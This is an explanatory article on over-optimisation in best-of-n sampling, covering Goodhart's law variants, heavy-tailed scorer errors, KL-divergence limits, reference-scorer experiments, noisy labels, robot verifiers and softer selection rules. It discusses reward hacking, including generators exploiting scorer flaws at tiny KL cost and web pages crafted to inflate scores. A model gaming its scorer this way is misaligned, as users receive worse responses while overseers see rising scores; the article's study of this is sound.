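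With this formula, quality either rises steadily or falls steadily. It can instead rise and then fall when the scores of bad responses are more spread out than those of good ones. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, analyse questions with right and wrong answers, where best-of-n succeeds if the highest-scoring correct response scores above the highest-scoring wrong one. Suppose correct responses have a mean score of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and wrong ones have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.5. A correct response then outscores a wrong one 71% of the time, so a second candidate helps. But as n increases, the best score in each group rises roughly in proportion to the group's standard deviation times √(2 ln n), so the best wrong score rises faster and eventually exceeds the best correct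 one.

Setting the two best scores equal gives the approximate number of candidates at which this happens:

n* = exp((difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²))

In this example n* is about 7. If the wrong responses had a standard deviation of 1.25 instead of 1.5, n* would be about 3,000. Yano and colleagues caution that n* is the number of candidates at which the wrong responses catch up, which is not exactly the best number to use. The formula is sensitive to small errors in the standard deviations, so it is more useful for understanding the decline than for predicting it.

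Wrong answers may have more varied scores because some are obvious nonsense and others look flawless. Gui, Shao and colleagues simulated scorers whose noise was greatest for the worst responses. In the most severe case, true quality fell by 1.94 standard deviations from its peak and ended up below that of a random response. A scorer could rank as many as 82.8% of pairs correctly and still produce a decline.

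### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

These examples fit a classification that researchers use well beyond language models. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways optimising a measure can break its link to the goal.

A *regressional* effect is the winner's curse, in which selecting for a high score also selects for errors that raise the score. An *extremal* effect occurs when selection reaches cases where the usual relationship between measure and goal no longer holds. For example, a wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. The rare flaw is an extremal effect. *Embedded Agency* (2019) likens the difference between the two effects to that between interpolation and extrapolation, and says extremal effects are harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply, often with little warning.

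A *causal* effect comes from intervening in the system. Wind speed is a good guide to where to build a windmill, but many windmills in one place will slow the wind. An *adversarial* effect requires someone with different goals who responds to the measure. In the best-known story, which may be a legend, the British authorities in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it.

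Selection alone can produce regressional and extremal effects, so both can arise when a system only samples from a fixed generator. Causal effects require an intervention, such as instructing the generator to write longer answers. If a generator's longer answers tend to be more informative, choosing the longest of several candidates will tend to find an informative one, but instructing the generator to write more may produce only padding. Gao and colleagues use "causal" more loosely and include selection for length, though they expect it to look like a regressional effect in their data.

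Adversarial effects require another party, and some can occur even when the generator is fixed. If the generator reads web pages, someone could write a page designed to make any response that quotes it score highly, and best-of-n would then favour those responses. Training the generator on the score can lead to both causal and adversarial effects, so it is riskier than selection alone.

Gao and colleagues found that quality eventually fell in their experiments. With independent normal noise it would have kept rising, so they concluded that something else must be involved. Using this classification, they attribute the decline mainly to extremal effects. They did not expect adversarial effects because the models they used in 2022 could not manipulate a scorer, and they warned that their results might not hold for models that can.

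### Heavy-tailed errors

Extreme scoring errors can stop selection from improving quality, even when the errors are unrelated to quality. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of a value above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential as t grows. Wealth is heavy-tailed, and some people have a million times the average, whereas no one is twice as tall as the average adult because height is light-tailed.

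Suppose a response's score is its quality plus an error, and quality is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A response that scores 10 might have a quality of 5 and an error of 5, or an average quality of 0 and an error of 10. If the error is also normal with a standard deviation of 1, the even split is about 70 billion times as likely. If the error instead follows Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, a common heavy-tailed distribution, average quality with an error of 10 is about 20,000 times as likely as the even split. An extremely high score is therefore good evidence of quality when errors are normal, but evidence only of an extremely large error when they are heavy-tailed.

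Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the error in the score is independent of quality and its tail is heavy enough compared with that of quality, the average quality of responses scoring above a threshold returns to the unselected average as the threshold rises. Very strong selection is therefore about as good as no selection. This can still be over-optimisation, since quality may rise before it falls back.

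The same happens with best-of-n. Gui, Shao and colleagues show that if quality has an upper limit and scoring errors are independent of quality, then quality rises towards that limit as n grows when the errors are normal. It levels off when the error tails shrink exponentially, and eventually falls back to the average when they are heavy. The decline may appear only at large n. In simulations with up to 512 candidates, quality turned down for t-distributed errors with 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom, but was still rising at 512 with 30 degrees of freedom, where the tail is much closer to normal.

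Developers who train a generator on a score often limit the KL divergence from the original generator, hoping that small changes will be safe. Kwa and colleagues proved that when the score's errors are heavy-tailed, a generator can reach an arbitrarily high average score with almost no KL divergence and no gain in quality. Suppose the chance of a score above t is 1/t³, so that one response in a billion scores above 1,000. A generator that produced such responses 1% of the time would raise its average score by about 15 points at a KL divergence of only 0.15 nats, less than a quarter of the divergence from best-of-4 sampling. If 0.01% of its responses scored above 100,000 instead, the average would rise by the same 15 points at a divergence of 0.0024 nats, and almost every user would get the same responses as before.

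With lighter tails, this trick requires a much larger KL divergence. If the chance of a score above t were e^−t, producing responses above 1,000 for 1% of requests would add 10 points to the average score but require a divergence of 9.9 nats. Aiming for more extreme scores would not reduce the divergence needed for the same gain. A limit on KL divergence does offer some protection against harm. If quality itself is light-tailed, a generator with a very small KL divergence has nearly the same average quality as before.

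Best-of-n exploits this weakness less efficiently because a response's chance of being selected depends only on its rank, not on how extreme its score is. Limiting the KL divergence of best-of-n just means limiting n, and the right limit depends on where the scorer's errors begin to dominate.

Kwa and colleagues also tested whether reward model scores have heavy tails. They scored 16,000 responses from a Llama model with the reward model Starling 7B, and the scores looked roughly normal. Another reward model's scores for 30,000 random strings also looked roughly normal, although Starling's scores for random strings were ambiguous. A search for high-scoring text found little to exploit. Using the best example for 1% of requests would have required a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and raised the average score by less than 0.03. They tested only two fairly small models and could not search all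 possible text.

Light-tailed errors that are independent of quality should not cause over-optimisation, yet Gao and colleagues observed it. Kwa and colleagues think this happened because errors are not independent of quality, which fits the examples of rare flaws and unequal spreads. They also acknowledge that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavy-tailed errors even though the public ones did not. The first explanation seems more likely, because a scorer trained on typical responses would probably misjudge unusual bad ones.

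Stronger selection can also lower true quality when the score's error depends on that quality. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which further optimisation is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct an example of the strong form in which the error is heavy-tailed and tends to be larger when quality is lower. As the score rises in this example, quality falls to its lowest possible value. It falls faster when the tail is lighter, so the weight of the tail alone does not determine how much harm selection does.

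They also describe a harmless case. When quality and error are both normally distributed and quality varies more than error, the correlation between score and quality among the highest-scoring responses shrinks towards zero as selection gets stronger, but average quality keeps rising. An operator who finds that score and quality are barely correlated among the top responses therefore can't conclude from this alone that selection has gone too far.

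### How often quality can turn

Khalaf and colleagues tried to establish which shapes are possible at all. Their theorem states that as n grows, the expected true quality of best-of-n either always moves in one direction or has exactly one turning point. It requires that true quality be bounded, and that stronger selection shift probability towards higher scores in a regular way. Best-of-n meets the second condition, because changing from 4 candidates to 8 multiplies a response's chance of delivery by a factor that rises steadily with its score. Four patterns remain:

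| Their name | True quality as n grows | A scorer that would cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonic improvement | Rises throughout | One with independent normal noise |
| Reward hacking | Rises, then falls | One that overrates a rare flaw |
| Reward grokking | Falls, then rises | One that usually prefers worse responses but recognises a rare excellent one |
| Immediate decline | Falls throughout | One whose errors strongly favour bad responses |

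The theorem is too broad as stated. Suppose true quality is 0 for the lower-scoring half of responses, 1 from the 50th to the 99th percentile of score, 0 from the 99th to the 99.999th, and 1 above that. Expected quality is then 0.49 with one candidate, 0.82 with 20, 0.01 with 1,000 and almost exactly 1 with a million, so it rises, falls and then rises again. The proof applies a result about a fixed function to a function that changes with n, the number of candidates.

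Gui, Shao and colleagues prove that when the highest-scoring of n candidates is chosen, the curve of average true quality against n can't have more turning points than the curve of average true quality against score percentile. An additional candidate changes the outcome only if it outscores the current winner. For the old winner to be below a percentile u and the new one above it, all n earlier candidates must fall below u and the new one must not, which has probability u^n × (1 − u). This probability is largest at u = n/(n + 1), which is the 90th percentile for the tenth candidate and the 99th for the hundredth. The effect of each further candidate therefore depends on a higher part of the percentile curve, averaged over a range of percentiles, and this averaging can smooth out turning points but can't create them.

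If quality rises with the score to a single peak and then falls, quality under best-of-n also has at most one peak as n increases, as Khalaf and colleagues say. This is probably the usual case, since the curve with two turns is contrived. HedgeTune, their method for finding the best n from labelled examples, relies on there being only one peak.

Khalaf and colleagues predict the pattern from whether quality rises or falls with the score at each end of the percentile curve. The lower end is a poor predictor because even best-of-2 rarely delivers one of the lowest-scoring responses. For right-or-wrong answers, Yano and colleagues have a simpler test of the step from one candidate to two. The second candidate helps if a correct response outscores a wrong one more than half the time. As the number of candidates grows, quality approaches that of the highest-scoring responses the generator can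 produce.

Khalaf and colleagues call their theorem "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", and their abstract describes a rise and then a fall in true quality as inevitable for a broad class of selection methods. The theorem doesn't support that, because steady improvement is one of the four patterns it allows. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) illustrates this with a scorer that adds the same constant to every true score. All its scores are wrong, but it ranks responses perfectly, so selecting from more candidates never does harm. A decline is inevitable only if the very highest-scoring responses are worse than those selected from some smaller number of candidates. That depends on the scorer and the generator, so an operator has to measure it.

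Measuring only the average quality over all prompts can also mislead. Suppose the scorer is perfect on 90% of prompts and has the rare flaw described above on the other 10%. Going from 64 candidates to 256 raises the overall average from 2.14 to 2.38, even though quality on the affected prompts falls from 0.28 to −1.63.

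## Experiments on when quality starts to fall

Theory predicts that some scorers will select worse responses once there are enough candidates, but not whether a given scorer will start to do so at 20 candidates or at 20 million. Finding that point requires measuring true quality at many values of n. People could rate the responses, but the difference in quality between best-of-32 and best-of-64 is usually small, so each point on the curve would need many ratings.

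### A large scorer in place of people

Gao and colleagues avoided this cost by letting a large reward model play the part of the human raters. They call it the gold reward model, and a plainer name is *reference scorer*. An experiment of this kind has four steps:

1. The generator writes pairs of responses to many prompts, and the reference scorer marks the better response in each pair.
2. The researchers train a smaller scorer on these pairs, as a company would train a reward model on people's choices.
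3. The generator writes a large pool of new candidates for each test prompt, and the smaller scorer picks the best of n.
4. Both scorers rate the winner. The smaller one supplies the quality score, and the reference scorer's rating stands in for true quality.

If the smaller scorer's ratings keep rising with n while the reference scorer's ratings fall, selection has gone too far. Because the reference scorer can rate the whole pool, the researchers can use WebGPT's method to calculate the result for every n without sampling again.

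In the 2022 experiments, the reference scorer had 6 billion parameters and came from InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The smaller scorers had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. A generator with 1.2 billion parameters responded to a broad mix of written instructions. The reference scorer labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers held back 10,000 of these pairs to test the smaller scorers. The response with the higher reference score always counted as better, so the labels contained no random errors.

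### The shape of the curve

As n grew, the reference score first rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues found that a simple formula describes the average reference score of the winners, counting an unselected response as 0:

R = d × (a − b × d), where d = √KL

The coefficient a sets how fast quality rises at first, and b sets how quickly the rise slows. The slope of the curve is a − 2bd, so quality peaks at d = a/(2b), where R is a²/(4b). Quality returns to the level of an unselected response at d = a/b, which is twice the distance of the peak and therefore four times its KL divergence. If quality peaks at best-of-16, with a divergence of 1.84 nats, the whole gain is lost at 7.34 nats, which corresponds to about 4,200 candidates.

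The researchers chose this formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 candidates, and then ran best-of-n with up to 60,000. The formula predicted the new results well, which is better evidence than a close fit to data they already had. But they found it by trying different shapes rather than deriving it from a theory. It also can't hold indefinitely, because it predicts that quality falls without limit, and best-of-n can't deliver anything worse than the worst response the generator can write.

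The researchers could not find a satisfactory formula for the smaller scorer's own ratings. This is a problem for operators, who see only those ratings and want to use them to find where quality peaks.

### Larger scorers, more data and larger generators

Both a and b changed smoothly with the size of the scorer, roughly with the logarithm of its parameter count. Larger scorers had a smaller b, so their gains wore off more slowly. Halving b while a stays the same doubles the greatest possible gain and quadruples the KL divergence at which it occurs, so a peak at 16 candidates would move to about 4,200.

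More training data also raised the reference scores and reduced the decline, though less regularly. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, scorers of every size did little better than guessing. Repeating the same pairs hardly helped. A scorer that guesses has an average penalty of 0.693 on held-out pairs. Training on 2,000 pairs lowered the penalty to 0.686 after one pass and 0.684 after four, while one pass through 8,000 different pairs lowered it to 0.655.

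Gao and colleagues suspected that two scorers with the same penalty on held-out pairs would withstand selection equally well, whether they reached that penalty through their size or their training data. They found weak evidence for this. The earlier example of a rare flaw shows that it can't be true of all scorers, but it may be true of scorers from the same family trained on the same kind of data.

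The size of the generator had little effect on when quality started to fall. A generator with 6 billion parameters wrote better responses than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from selection, but quality peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both. The gap between the smaller scorer's ratings and the reference scorer's was also almost the same. An operator who moves to a larger generator may therefore not need to change n, although two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

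Reinforcement learning against the same scorers followed a different curve, R = d × (a − b × log d). It needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve quality and to damage it. At equal quality scores, the two methods were much more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak. Penalising KL divergence during training had about the same effect on true quality as stopping earlier, but the researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings.

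### The reference scorer is itself a model

One question in the experiment was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The generator's answers to it show what can go wrong with a reference scorer.

| Candidates (n) | Winning response | Smaller scorer's rating | Reference scorer's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A muddled sentence about tornadoes | 0.90 | −0.34 |
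| 3,000 | A definition of a bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A description of potholes | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The right answer is a sponge, but the reference scorer rated the potholes highest. A person would have seen quality collapse after n = 10, whereas the reference scorer's ratings fell and then rose to a new high. Results for single questions are erratic, so the researchers rely on averages over many questions. Averaging removes random errors but not the reference scorer's systematic ones.

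The main limit of all such experiments is that they measure how far a small model's scores diverge from a large one's, so a weakness that both models share, such as scoring long or confident answers too highly, does not show up as a decline. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that they did not capture the difference between the labels and what people want. They also note that the reward models may resemble one another, which could make the results a poor guide to scorers trained on human choices. Both problems suggest that true quality may start to fall earlier than these experiments indicate. But most of their scorers were tiny by present standards, and with a modern scorer quality may well keep rising for longer before it falls.

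### How much selection the data can support

Gao and colleagues varied the amount of training data but found no clear law for its effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons used to train the scorer and K is the KL divergence, the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

The proof makes the simplifying assumption that the true quality of every possible response is drawn independently from the same normal distribution, with standard deviation σ, and that only a share p of responses make sense for any given prompt. Two limits then apply. A system that moves its output by K nats can gain at most σ√(2K), however good the scorer is. The second limit comes from the data. M comparisons can involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. The data contain no information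 about any other response, so a system can do no better than pick the best of those 2pM, for a gain of at most about σ√(2 log(2pM)). The smaller limit caps the gain, so more data doesn't help when K is smaller than log M, and more candidates don't help when log M is smaller than K.

Aouad and colleagues conclude that K should grow in step with log(pM). Since K is close to ln n − 1 for best-of-n, n could then grow in proportion to M, the number of comparisons. But they prove only that a system can reach a gain of about σ√(2 log(p√(2M))), which would let n grow with the square root of M. Doubling the number of comparisons would therefore justify between 1.4 and 2 times as many candidates.

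The law is much less helpful for choosing n. Suppose there are 300,000 comparisons and p is 1%. The rule K = log(pM) gives 8 nats, or about 8,200 candidates, but the provable gain stops growing at about 2 nats, or 20 candidates. An operator also cannot directly measure p, which represents how well comparisons made for one prompt carry over to others.

Quality doesn't fall under the law itself, either. The proof assumes a scorer that makes the best possible use of its data, so extra selection may not help, but it does no harm. Real scorers make mistakes, and extra selection can favour the responses they overrate.

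To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a reference scorer with 70 billion parameters and trained scorers with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. Their generator wrote 600 responses to each of 1,000 real user prompts, which gave 300 pairs per prompt. They trained scorers on between 600 and 300,000 of these pairs. For testing, the generator wrote 8,192 responses to each of 128 other prompts. The researchers recorded the highest average reference score that each scorer reached at any n, and fitted four formulas to the results for ten amounts of data. R² is the share of the variation that a formula accounts for:

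| Peak gain grows with | R² with clean labels, 0.6B scorer | R² with noisy labels, 0.6B scorer |
|---|---|---|
| √log M | 0.992 | 0.951 |
| log M | 0.990 | 0.954 |
| √M | 0.803 | 0.775 |
| M | 0.571 | 0.537 |

The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M, but they hardly distinguish √log M from log M. With noisy labels, log M fits slightly better, but with clean labels, statistical tests favour √log M for the two larger scorers. The choice makes little practical difference, because returns diminish steeply under both formulas. Going from 300,000 comparisons to 600,000 would add 9% of the improvement seen between 600 and 300,000 under √log M, and 11% under log M. Even going to 30 million would add only 59% or 74%, respectively.

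The fits describe the height of the peak and do not test the rule for where it occurs. They also assume that the operator has found the best n, since the researchers chose it using the reference scores. Every prompt contributed 300 pairs, so larger datasets also covered more prompts, and the experiment can't separate the benefit of more comparisons from the benefit of more varied ones.

### Noisy labels

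People often disagree about which of two responses is better, and the same person may choose differently on another day. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) tested how this inconsistency affects best-of-n. They built a simulator in which 13 differently prompted language models label pairs of responses, and reversed some of the labels at random. They trained reward models on the labels for 10,000 prompts, then used the reward models to select among responses from a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model. They measured quality as the share of 805 test instructions on which evaluators preferred the selected response to an OpenAI model's response.

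With no reversed labels, quality kept rising as n increased. It did not decline with 17.5% reversed, but it did with 25% and 35%. At 25%, the best n was about 16. Dubois and colleagues also trained a reward model on labels from crowd workers and had people judge the results. Quality again eventually fell as they optimised harder. A cleaner simulation, in which GPT-4 labelled every pair with a single prompt, showed no decline and would have led them to recommend far too much selection.

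*Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) describes 25% noise as the level of disagreement in real preference data. But disagreement and error are different quantities. Two raters who each independently make mistakes 15% of the time will disagree on about 25% of pairs. Dubois and colleagues' measurements suggest that real raters fall between their two simulations. A single human label differed from the majority of other labels 35% of the time, compared with 43% for simulated raters with 25% of labels reversed and 26% for the same raters without reversals. The threshold of n = 16 may therefore be somewhat too low for human labels of that kind.

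One way to understand the effect is that noise destroys information. By the standard measure in information theory, a yes-or-no label that is wrong 25% of the time carries about a fifth as much information as a reliable one, so 10,000 such labels carry roughly as much as 1,900 reliable ones. An operator can at least partly make up for this with more data. When Aouad and colleagues ran a version of their experiment in which noise changed 33.6% of the labels, the peak still rose with the number of comparisons in much the same way.

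But Gao and colleagues found a decline even with perfectly consistent labels, so noise isn't necessary for one. They used smaller scorers than the 7-billion-parameter reward models in AlpacaFarm and tested up to 60,000 candidates, while Dubois and colleagues stopped at 1,024. Either difference could explain why clean labels prevented a decline in AlpacaFarm but not in Gao and colleagues' study.

### Strong scorers and known answers

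A reference scorer is unnecessary when problems have known answers. Yano and colleagues used a public collection of maths and programming problems with 10,000 responses to each, covering 2,878 combinations of a problem and a generator. They scored all the responses with reward models ranked near the top of RewardBench 2 and calculated how often the highest-scoring response was correct. They separately examined the cases where more selection led to worse answers.

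| Scorer | Cases | n = 32 | n = 512 | n = 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 8B | All | 33.5% | 37.3% | 39.5% |
| Skywork, 8B | Those that decline | 15.7% | 16.1% | 4.9% |
| Skywork, 1.7B | All | 32.6% | 35.5% | 37.3% |
| Skywork, 1.7B | Those that decline | 15.8% | 15.8% | 3.7% |
| Llama-based, 8B | All | 31.5% | 33.4% | 34.3% |
| Llama-based, 8B | Those that decline | 19.0% | 17.4% | 5.7% |

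For all three scorers, overall accuracy was still rising at 8,192 candidates. This is good evidence that a strong scorer can withstand far more selection than most services would ever apply. The average hides cases that get much worse, as in the earlier example of a scorer with a flaw on 10% of prompts. The researchers grouped these cases by their decline, so the decline itself is expected, but its timing is informative. With the Skywork scorers, accuracy in these cases was no lower at 512 candidates than at 32, and nearly all of the decline came after 512.

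The declining group may grow as the number of candidates increases. In about 71% of cases, correct responses had a higher average score, but wrong responses had more widely spread scores. If scores are normally distributed, a wrong response will eventually score highest in these cases as candidates are added, though perhaps only well beyond any realistic number.

*Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) reports a plateau instead of a fall. On maths problems, a strong generator, Llama 3.1 8B, stopped improving after a small number of candidates with every scoring method tested, while a weaker one, MetaMath-Mistral-7B, kept improving as more were added. The weaker generator's first few candidates often included no correct response, so generating more made it more likely that there was a correct one to select.

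Reasoning also helps a scorer withstand optimisation, but the available evidence comes from training, which can optimise against the scorer much more strongly than best-of-n. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) compares 1.7-billion-parameter judges that reason before giving a verdict with judges of the same size that answer directly, and uses a 120-billion-parameter model as the reference scorer. Generators trained with either kind of judge eventually received very high scores from that judge, while their reference scores declined. The reference scores fell to a very low level with judges that answered directly, but peaked higher and declined less with reasoning judges.

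### Choosing a robot's next movement

Best-of-n can also be used to choose actions. A vision-language-action model turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking...*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) had one such model, π0.5, propose up to 75 short sequences of movements in each round. A verifier simulated each sequence, rated its safety and its progress on the task, and picked the one it rated highest. The robot carried out that sequence, and the process started again.

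The robot was simulated too, so the researchers knew exactly what each movement would do. They deliberately built errors into the verifier. In one version, its object positions were off by around 10 centimetres. Another version overestimated how strongly the arm responded, and a third underestimated it. The researchers ran each of 60 tasks, such as putting an apple on a plate without touching nearby obstacles, ten times per setting.

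| Verifier | Candidates (n) | Tasks completed safely | Runs with a safety violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 43.8% | 10.3% |
| With errors (average of three kinds) | 75 | 47.0% | 9.1% |
| Perfect | 75 | 49.8% | 4.5% |

Across all tasks, choosing among 75 candidates with a faulty verifier was still slightly better than not choosing. The verifier's errors eliminated about half of the possible gain in safe completion and most of the possible gain in safety. A perfect verifier reached about 50% with only five candidates, so the other 70 added little even without errors.

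Some groups of tasks did show a decline. In one group involving simulated human hands, safe completion fell from 82% with 30 candidates to 70% with 75, and violations rose from 10% to 18%. When the robot had to hand over a can of soda, success fell from 50% with 5 candidates to 10% with 75. Khattar and colleagues say they picked these examples after seeing the results. The soda figures come from ten runs each, so success fell from five runs to one, and chance alone would produce a difference that large about 14% of the time. The decline in the group with human hands is more convincing because safe completion still fell, from 77% to 64%, when the researchers included more runs. But the verifier's scores also fell in that group, so it isn't a clear case of the score rising while quality drops.

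The researchers counted how often the chosen movement was unsafe even though the verifier had predicted it to be safe. They went back to decisions with 75 recorded candidates, discarded every candidate that the verifier predicted to be unsafe, and chose the one with the best progress score from the rest. The chosen movement was unsafe in 95 decisions when they used only the first 5 candidates, and in 161 when they used all 75. Part of this increase may be because the 5-candidate count left out 268 decisions in which the verifier predicted none of the candidates to be safe, whereas with 75 candidates it always predicted at least one to be safe. With the other two kinds of verifier error, the count rose from 17 to 50 and from 16 to 42.

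### Between 4 and 64 candidates

Services that use best-of-n often generate between 4 and 64 candidates. Gao and colleagues' formula shows how much an operator would lose by choosing the wrong number in that range. The table gives the share of the greatest possible gain that each n achieves for two imaginary scorers:

| Candidates (n) | Scorer whose peak is at 16 | Scorer whose peak is at 64 |
|---|---|---|
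| 4 | 83% | 70% |
| 16 | 100% | 94% |
| 64 | 90% | 100% |
| 256 | 67% | 96% |
| 1,024 | 36% | 87% |

The quality curve is flat near its peak, so using four times as many candidates as the peak loses at most 10% of the gain in these examples. If the scorer were so much worse that quality peaked at 4 candidates, best-of-64 would be worse than no selection.

The measured declines are mostly mild at this scale as well. In AlpacaFarm, with noisy labels, the best n was about 16, but evaluators still preferred the best-of-1,024 response to the comparison model's 45.0% of the time, compared with 36.7% for an unselected response. When people supplied both the labels and the verdicts, going from 16 candidates to 1,024 brought no improvement but did little harm. Dubois and colleagues list win rates of 51% for best-of-16, 50.7% for best-of-1,024 and 44.3% for no selection.

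Those preferences may somewhat overstate the benefit of selection. Best-of-16 roughly doubled the average response length, from 278 characters to 570, and the human raters chose the longer of two responses 62% of the time. If some of the extra length was padding, part of the measured gain did not reflect better responses, even at a small n.

The danger between 4 and 64 candidates therefore comes mainly from scorers that are poor to begin with, for instance because they learned from too few or too inconsistent comparisons, or because the service's prompts differ from those in their training data. With a good scorer, the computing required is likely to limit the number of candidates before quality starts to fall. Yano and colleagues' best scorer gained one percentage point when the number of candidates rose from 32 to 64, which doubled the computing.

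## Selection rules that trust the score less

An operator with a weak scorer can improve it or rely on it less. The simplest way to rely on it less is to generate fewer candidates, which also saves computation. Other rules keep all the candidates but change how the system chooses among them. Each rule has a setting for how much to trust the score. The best setting depends on how good the scorer is, which the operator cannot tell from the scores alone.

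### Choosing the number of candidates

To find the best n, an operator needs responses with both quality scores and trustworthy ratings of true quality. WebGPT's method of reusing one pool of candidates then gives the average true quality of the selected response for every n up to the size of the pool, and the operator picks the n with the highest average.

HedgeTune, the method by Khalaf and colleagues, finds the best n by solving an equation. It first replaces each score with its percentile u, the share of the generator's responses that score lower. The labelled data then give r(u), the true quality of responses at each percentile. Best-of-n makes a response at percentile u n × u^(n−1) times as likely to reach the user, so expected quality is the average of r(u) × n × u^(n−1) over all percentiles. At the best n, a tiny change in n leaves this average the same:

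∫ r(u) × (1 + n ln u) × u^(n−1) du = 0, with u running from 0 to 1

Suppose true quality equals the score percentile up to 0.95 and is 0 above that, because the highest-scoring responses are all flawed. The expected quality of best-of-n is n/(n + 1) × 0.95^(n+1), and solving HedgeTune's equation gives n ≈ 3.9, which it rounds to 4. Best-of-4 has an expected quality of 0.62, compared with 0.45 for a single response and 0.39 for best-of-16. For plain best-of-n, calculating the whole curve works about as well as solving the equation and would also reveal any second peak. The equation is more useful for rules whose setting can take any value, such as the one in the next section.

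The main difficulty is getting the ratings of true quality. Khalaf and colleagues treat this as a one-time calibration, and suggest that an LLM judge or a reward model too expensive for everyday use could supply them. That is much cheaper than human rating, but the calibration will miss any weakness that the judge or reward model shares with the everyday scorer. The calibration also has to be repeated when the generator, the scorer or the mix of requests changes.

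Best-of-n tends to deliver high-scoring responses, but a random sample of 1,000 responses will include only about ten from the top 1% of scores. An operator would do better to label additional high-scoring responses and give each of them less weight in the calculation to make up for their greater number.

### Soft best-of-n

Plain best-of-n always delivers the top candidate, even if its lead is tiny. *Soft best-of-n* picks a candidate at random, with better odds for higher scores. The probability of picking candidate i is

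P(i) = exp(λ × score of i) / Σ exp(λ × score of j)

where the sum covers all n candidates. With λ = 0, every candidate is equally likely, and as λ grows, the rule approaches plain best-of-n. Suppose three candidates score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. The last two columns of the table give the expected true quality in two cases. In one, the scores are exactly right. In the other, the top candidate is worthless and the other two scores are right.

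| Rule | Chance of each candidate | Expected quality, scores right | Expected quality, top one worthless |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 2 | 44%, 36%, 20% | 0.78 | 0.39 |
| λ = 20 | 88%, 12%, 0.03% | 0.89 | 0.10 |
| Plain best-of-3 | 100%, 0%, 0% | 0.90 | 0 |

Soft selection gives somewhat lower quality when the scorer is right, but a smaller loss when it is wrong. Of these three rules, plain selection is best if the top-scoring candidate is worthless in under 11% of cases, λ = 20 is best between 11% and 26%, and λ = 2 is best above 26%.

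Doubling every score has the same effect as doubling λ, so a value that works for one scorer may be useless for another. Converting scores to percentiles first avoids this. In *Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens*, Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026) generated 256 responses per prompt for this conversion, which would be a lot of extra work for a live service. They also proved that with scores between 0 and 1, the KL divergence of soft best-of-n is at most

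ln(n / (1 + (n − 1) × e^(−λ)))

This limit never exceeds λ, however large n is. With λ = 2, selecting from a million candidates applies at most 2 nats of selection pressure, whereas plain best-of-n could apply almost 13.

Khalaf and colleagues tested the rule on 60,000 responses to a single prompt. They set the quality score equal to true quality except among the top-scoring responses, where a higher score meant lower quality. Even when this affected only the top 5%, soft selection with the best λ delivered about 10% more true quality than plain best-of-n once there were around 50 candidates. In a more realistic test, they trained small reward models on the preferences of a reference scorer, with 25% label noise in some runs. Soft selection then kept quality at its peak as candidates were added. When a model's scores always conflicted with the reference scorer's, the best λ was 0, which means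 ignoring the model's scores. These results depend on the operator knowing the right λ. Plain best-of-n can also avoid the decline in quality if the operator knows the right n.

Aminian and colleagues compared a strong scorer with a weak one on prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, using an LLM judge's harmlessness ratings as a stand-in for true quality. With the weak scorer, the ratings under plain best-of-n declined at large n, and soft selection reduced the decline. But all the weak scorer's results lay within about 0.04 of each other on the harmlessness scale, while the strong scorer's varied by around 0.3. Replacing the weak scorer would therefore have helped far more than softening the selection. The theory also favours plain selection when the scorer has no errors, because randomness then only leads to good candidates being passed over.

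Khalaf and colleagues also propose *Best-of-Poisson*, which is best-of-n with n drawn at random for each request. The value of n is 1 plus a number drawn from a Poisson distribution, which describes counts of random events. For a given average score, the method's KL divergence is within 0.007 nats of the lowest possible. Its only setting is the average number of candidates, and setting this too high still leads to over-optimisation.

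### Combining several scorers

One scorer may overrate a response that another scores accurately, so an operator can use several. The system can then rank candidates by their average score or by their lowest score. Suppose three scorers give one candidate 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, and another 0.65, 0.6 and 0.6. The first ranks higher by average, at 0.70 against 0.62, but the second ranks higher by lowest score, at 0.6 against 0.3. Ranking by lowest score protects better against a flaw that only one scorer detects, but it also means that one mistakenly low score can eliminate a good response.

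How much averaging helps depends on whether the scorers make the same mistakes. If each of K scorers has errors with variance V, and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average error is

V × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/K)

If scorers' errors are independent, averaging five scorers reduces the error variance to a fifth of a single scorer's. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging five reduces it only to 60%, and no number of scorers can bring it below 50%.

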